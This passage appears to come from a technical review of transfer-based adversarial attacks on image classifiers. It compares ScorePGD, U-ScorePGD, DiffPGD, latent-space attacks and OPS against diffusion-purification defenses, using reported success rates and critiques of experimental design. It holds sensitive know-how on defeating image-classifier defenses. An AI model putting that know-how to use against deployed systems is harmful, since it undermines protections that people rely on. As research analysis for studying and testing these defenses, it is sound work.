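The gradient of this log-probability is called a score, hence the name. ScorePGD uses no other surrogate. U-ScorePGD, the "universal" version, adds the ordinary surrogate's loss on the image without noise:

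$$\max_{x'}\ J\big(f(x'),y\big)-\log g\big(y\mid x'_s,s\big).$$

ScorePGD and U-ScorePGD both keep the perturbation within the budget, as PGD does. Neither runs a diffusion model, so they are much faster than DiffPGD. For 50 steps on a 256×256 image, DiffPGD took about 23 seconds, ScorePGD about 2 and U-ScorePGD 2.7. At 512×512, the times were about 50, 3.1 and 3.8 seconds. The comparison uses the version of DiffPGD that needs less computation, so the advantage over the full version should be larger.

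Kang and colleagues considered training classifiers at different noise levels to guide their own attack, but judged that this would take too much computation. An attacker can avoid this training on ImageNet by using an existing classifier, but would probably have to train one for another dataset.

### From ViT-B/16 to Swin-B

Lei and colleagues ran one experiment with transformers, using ViT-B/16 as the ordinary surrogate and Swin-B as the target. They don't state the perturbation budget, but it was probably 16/255, because DiffPGD fooled the purified surrogate on 93.0% of images. In their ResNet-50 experiments, the corresponding rate was 93.4% at 16/255 and 69.4% at 8/255.

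| Attack | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Purified ViT-B/16 | Purified Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 45.6% | 61.0% | 19.2% |
| DiffPGD | 98.5% | 57.7% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
| ScorePGD | – | – | 54.6% | 51.2% |
| U-ScorePGD | 99.6% | 60.4% | 78.9% | 48.4% |

On unprotected Swin-B, DiffPGD gains 12.1 points over PGD, and U-ScorePGD gains another 2.7. The second gain could easily be chance. Lei and colleagues used a single random seed, and with 1,000 images, a common number in such tests, sampling error alone would be about two points. The main advantage of U-ScorePGD over DiffPGD on this target is therefore its speed.

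The differences are larger on purified Swin-B, where U-ScorePGD beats DiffPGD by 14 points and PGD by 29. Purification causes some errors, but it affects all four attacks' results equally, so it can't explain these gaps. Swin-B's error rate on purified clean images is unlikely to be much above 19.2%, since an attack rarely corrects a wrong prediction.

Adding ViT-B/16's loss to ScorePGD raises the success rate on purified ViT-B/16 from 54.6% to 78.9% but lowers it on purified Swin-B from 51.2% to 48.4%. The small drop on Swin-B may be due to chance, but a gain anywhere near the 24 points seen on ViT-B/16 can be ruled out. The benefit of ViT-B/16's loss after purification is evidently specific to ViT-B/16, and nearly all the success on purified Swin-B could come from the noise-trained classifier.

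Lei and colleagues don't report ScorePGD's fooling rate on unprotected Swin-B, which is needed to work out how much ViT-B/16's loss adds there, but it can be roughly estimated from their experiments on convolutional networks. At 16/255, purification lowered ScorePGD's rate by no more than 4.8 percentage points on any of five networks, and on ResNet-50 it made no difference. If the same holds for Swin-B, ScorePGD would fool the unprotected model on between 51% and 56% of images. That is more than PGD from ViT-B/16 achieves and not far below U-ScorePGD.

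### The contrast with ResNet-50

With ResNet-50 as the ordinary surrogate, DiffPGD hardly improves on PGD for two of the four unprotected targets. The next table gives the rates at 16/255, with the rate on the purified target after the slash. WRN-50 and WRN-101 are ResNets with wider layers.

| Attack | ResNet-101 | ResNet-18 | WRN-50 | WRN-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.3% / 14.3% | 71.4% / 23.0% | 79.0% / 12.3% | 69.2% / 12.5% |
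| DiffPGD | 84.1% / 33.7% | 77.5% / 38.7% | 79.5% / 33.7% | 74.8% / 30.7% |
| ScorePGD | 65.6% / 64.6% | 80.2% / 75.4% | 63.5% / 62.1% | 62.1% / 61.7% |
| U-ScorePGD | 89.9% / 36.5% | 85.6% / 49.4% | 87.6% / 36.9% | 81.8% / 34.3% |

PGD's success rates on the convolutional targets are already high, which leaves less room for improvement than on Swin-B. The gain is still larger on Swin-B when measured in odds, which account for this difference. DiffPGD raises the odds of success by 63% on Swin-B and by at most 38% on the convolutional targets.

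A likely reason is that ResNet-50 and its relatives share many sensitivities to fine detail. Purification removes fine detail from the image before the surrogate computes its gradient, so DiffPGD may exploit fewer of these shared sensitivities while gaining coarser patterns. This should reduce transfer less when the target shares fewer of them with the surrogate. However, Lei and colleagues changed the surrogate and the target together, so ViT-B/16 may instead benefit more from DiffPGD as a surrogate than ResNet-50 does. Attacking Swin-B from ResNet-50 with the same code would help separate the two explanations.

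Adding ResNet-50's loss also weakens the attack on purified targets far more than adding ViT-B/16's does. It lowers ScorePGD's rate on purified ResNet-101 from 64.6% to 36.5%, and even on purified ResNet-50, the surrogate itself, from 66.4% to 56.4%. U-ScorePGD takes the sign of the summed gradients, so each pixel moves in the direction given by whichever loss has the larger gradient there. If ResNet-50's gradient is usually the larger one and consists mostly of fine detail, much of the perturbation budget goes into patterns that the purifier then removes.

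PGD's rates on the purified surrogates fit this explanation. After purification, 61.0% of the PGD images made on ViT-B/16 still fool it, while only 35.1% of those made on ResNet-50 still fool ResNet-50. Jiang and Chen also measured a much smaller high-frequency share in ViT-B/16's gradient than in ResNet-50's. Gradient size could matter as well as frequency. Lei and colleagues report that U-ScorePGD sometimes gets stuck because one of its losses is easier to raise than the other. Scaling both gradients to the same length before adding them would show how much of the harm comes from this imbalance.

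### Is knowledge of noisy images the cause?

Lei and colleagues show that an attack can succeed against purified targets without running a diffusion model. They conclude that knowledge of noisy images, not the full diffusion process, makes these perturbations transfer, but their results don't establish this because using the noise-trained classifier changes several things at once.

The term $-\log g(y\mid x'_s,s)$ is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier, so U-ScorePGD combines two surrogates with equal weight, ViT-B/16 and $g$, which receives noisy images. Such combinations often transfer better than either model alone, and $g$ differs considerably from ViT-B/16. It is the first half of a diffusion network with a classification layer added, and it uses both convolutions and attention. On unprotected ResNet-101, U-ScorePGD (89.9%) beats both PGD (84.3%) and ScorePGD (65.6%), as one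 would expect from any useful combination.

The added noise also smooths the gradient. Lei and colleagues got the best overall results with $s=20$, which on the usual schedule gives noise with a standard deviation of about 10 brightness steps. Variance tuning, one of the averaging attacks, typically samples images within 24 brightness steps of the current one, a standard deviation of about 14. ScorePGD takes one sample per step, compared with 20 for variance tuning. Its direction changes with every draw, but the ten steps together average out part of the noise.

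Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that averaging over noise draws matters even when the purifier is inside the attack. DiffPGD uses one noise draw per step. Their own attack, PGDTransfer, computes full gradients through the same purifier and averages the loss over five draws. It raised the rate on ResNet-50 behind DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6%, and the average over an unprotected ResNet-50 and eight protected ones from 66.0% to 80.4%. All these targets use the same classifier as the surrogate, so the gains are in transfer between purifiers, not between architectures.

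Noise and filtering can't always replace a diffusion purifier in the attack, though. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a simple purifier that adds a little noise and blurs the image, PGDTransfer fooled ResNet-50 behind DiffPure on only 7.8% of images, compared with 6.0% for plain PGD. A test with equal noise would better show whether noise explains the diffusion purifier's benefit, because the simple purifier's noise had a standard deviation of only about 4 brightness steps, compared with about 59 for the diffusion purifier.

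Training on noisy images probably makes the classifier's own gradient smoother too. A classifier that has to recognise objects through heavy noise can't rely much on faint, fine patterns. Its gradient should then resemble that of an adversarially trained model, and such models can be very good surrogates. This is close to Lei and colleagues' explanation, since the knowledge of noisy images would be stored in the weights. But it would mean the classifier helps because it is smooth, and another smooth model might work just as well.

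Lei and colleagues' results favour light noise. Raising $s$ from 20 to 60 lowered ScorePGD's rate on ResNet-101 from 65.6% to 60.9%, and on purified ResNet-101 from 64.6% to 59.8%. They attribute this to heavy noise drowning out the perturbation, so that the loss stops responding to it. They didn't test the same classifier without added noise. If it did equally well, the benefit would have to come from its weights rather than the noise.

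They also suggest that ScorePGD misdirects the purifier, because the noise-trained classifier can steer a diffusion model towards a class. This probably doesn't happen in these tests, because Lei and colleagues took their purification settings from Xue and colleagues, whose diffusion model receives no guidance from a classifier. ScorePGD's perturbations more likely survive purification because they are coarse or already work on noisy images.

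Other attacks get past purification without using a purifier or a noise-trained classifier. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OPS fools a target protected by DiffPure on 88.9% of images and distribution-relevant fine-tuning on 75.3%, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. Both methods make the gradient less specific to the surrogate, OPS by averaging and fine-tuning by changing the weights. High success on ordinary models doesn't guarantee success against purification. P2FA, which attacks the surrogate's internal features, fools VGG-16 on 97.9% of images but the DiffPure target on only 22.2%.

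Six attacks with ViT-B/16 as a surrogate and Swin-B as the target could separate most of these causes. Every row with a second model would use the same design for that model.

| Second model | No added noise | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain PGD | Effect of noise as smoothing |
| Trained on clean images | Effect of a second surrogate | Second surrogate and smoothing together |
| Trained on noisy images | Effect of training on noise | U-ScorePGD |

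In the attack without a second model, the noise would go into ViT-B/16's input. Every attack should use the same total number of gradient computations, since U-ScorePGD computes two gradients per step and PGD computes one. If Lei and colleagues are right, both attacks in the bottom row should beat those in the middle row. If any second surrogate would work equally well, the two rows should give similar results. Replacing the noise-trained classifier with an adversarially trained one of the same design would then test whether smoothness alone is enough.

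The experiment should also be run in the opposite direction, with Swin-B as the surrogate, which Lei and colleagues never tried. Jiang and Chen found that Swin-B's gradient changes far more between nearby images than ViT-B/16's. Adding noise should therefore help attacks from Swin-B more than attacks from ViT-B/16 if the benefit comes mainly from smoothing, but the gain could be similar in both directions if it comes mainly from the second surrogate.

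### Optimising in a generative model's latent space

A generative model can also limit which perturbations the attack is able to produce. In Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, the attacker uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its encoder compresses a 256×256 image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) changes the code $z$ instead of the pixels. It minimises

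$$-\,\mathbb E_T\big[J\big(f(T(\operatorname{Dec}(z))),y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\ |\operatorname{Dec}(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Dec}$ is the decoder, $T$ is a random resize and crop, and $m$ is the number of colour values. The attack takes 150 steps with four random transformations each, which means 600 gradient computations on the surrogate. Every ten steps it also blurs the change to the latent code slightly.

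The decoder mostly turns small changes to the code into smooth changes in the picture. Shaar and colleagues found that the resulting perturbations have far more of their energy at low frequencies than those from pixel-based attacks. They argue that this is why LTA transfers well between architectures and survives purification.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA's largest gains were on transformers and purified targets. Its average rate on four transformers was 86.5%, compared with 72.8% for the best of seven other attacks. On ViT-B/16, LTA reached 71.3% and the best competitor 49.5%. On a target protected by DiffPure, LTA reached 63.9% and the best competitor 35.5%. On each of the four convolutional targets other than ResNet-50 itself, at least one competitor did better than LTA.

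These comparisons favour LTA because its perturbations exceed the budget. The second term in the objective discourages changes above 16/255 but doesn't prevent them. Shaar and colleagues set $\lambda=10$, so if every colour value exceeded the limit by 10 brightness steps, the penalty would be only about 0.4. The surrogate's loss can easily rise by more than that. Their image-quality measurements confirm the excess. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA's average signal-to-noise ratio is 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness steps. A strict budget of 16/255 would keep the ratio above 24 decibels for every image. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA fools ViT-B/16 on 93.7% of images, but the ratio is 18.8 decibels, or about 29 brightness steps.

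The stated budget seems to have little effect on the average success rate, which stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% when Shaar and colleagues varied the budget from 4/255 to 32/255. Part of the change to each image comes from the autoencoder itself. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack changes it by about 13 brightness steps on average, though this fools the target models on only 10.2% of images.

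The effects of perturbation size and frequency are also hard to separate in LTA's results. Blurring the latent changes more strongly should make the perturbation coarser, but it lowered the average rate from 97.8% to 82.3%. It probably also made the perturbation smaller, so this doesn't refute the frequency explanation. A fairer test would clip LTA's finished images to 16/255 and compare them with pixel-based perturbations of the same root-mean-square size.

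The benchmark also includes all seven attacks that Shaar and colleagues compared with LTA, and its rates for them are similar. It is therefore reasonable to compare LTA with the benchmark's strongest attacks. The next table shows two of the seven. BFA changes the surrogate's internal features, while DiffAttack changes a diffusion model's latent code and is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' method of the same name. All rates below are for attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a nominal budget of 16/255. Shaar and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

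| Attack | Study | ViT | Swin | Target with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | Shaar and colleagues | 29.4% | 47.7% | 35.5% |
| DiffAttack | Wang and colleagues | 30.7% | 47.1% | 34.3% |
| BFA | Shaar and colleagues | 49.5% | 83.4% | 26.9% |
| BFA | Wang and colleagues | 52.7% | 82.3% | 26.0% |
| LTA | Shaar and colleagues | 71.3% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Distribution-relevant fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues | 75.3% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
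| OPS | Wang and colleagues | 90.6% | 96.3% | 88.9% |

OPS does better than LTA on all three targets while keeping every colour value within the budget, but Shaar and colleagues didn't include OPS in their comparison. LTA's results therefore don't show that strong transfer to transformers or purified targets requires a generative model.

DiffAttack's low rates in both studies show that using a diffusion model isn't enough either. In the benchmark, it beats random resizing, which needs far less computation, by only 3.2 points on ViT and 1.8 on Swin. In Shaar and colleagues' timing, DiffAttack took 68 seconds per image and LTA took 38, while a variant of MI-FGSM took about half a second. DiffAttack has a larger advantage over random resizing on the DiffPure target, with 34.3% against 19.9%.

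DiffAttack's transfer rates are low partly because it tries to keep the image looking natural. Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether each image was original or modified. The participants judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be original, compared with 19.0% of LTA's and 91.5% of the unaltered ones. Eight people are too few for precise estimates, but the gap between the two attacks is large. LTA has higher transfer rates, but people notice its changes about as often as those made by ordinary pixel-based attacks.
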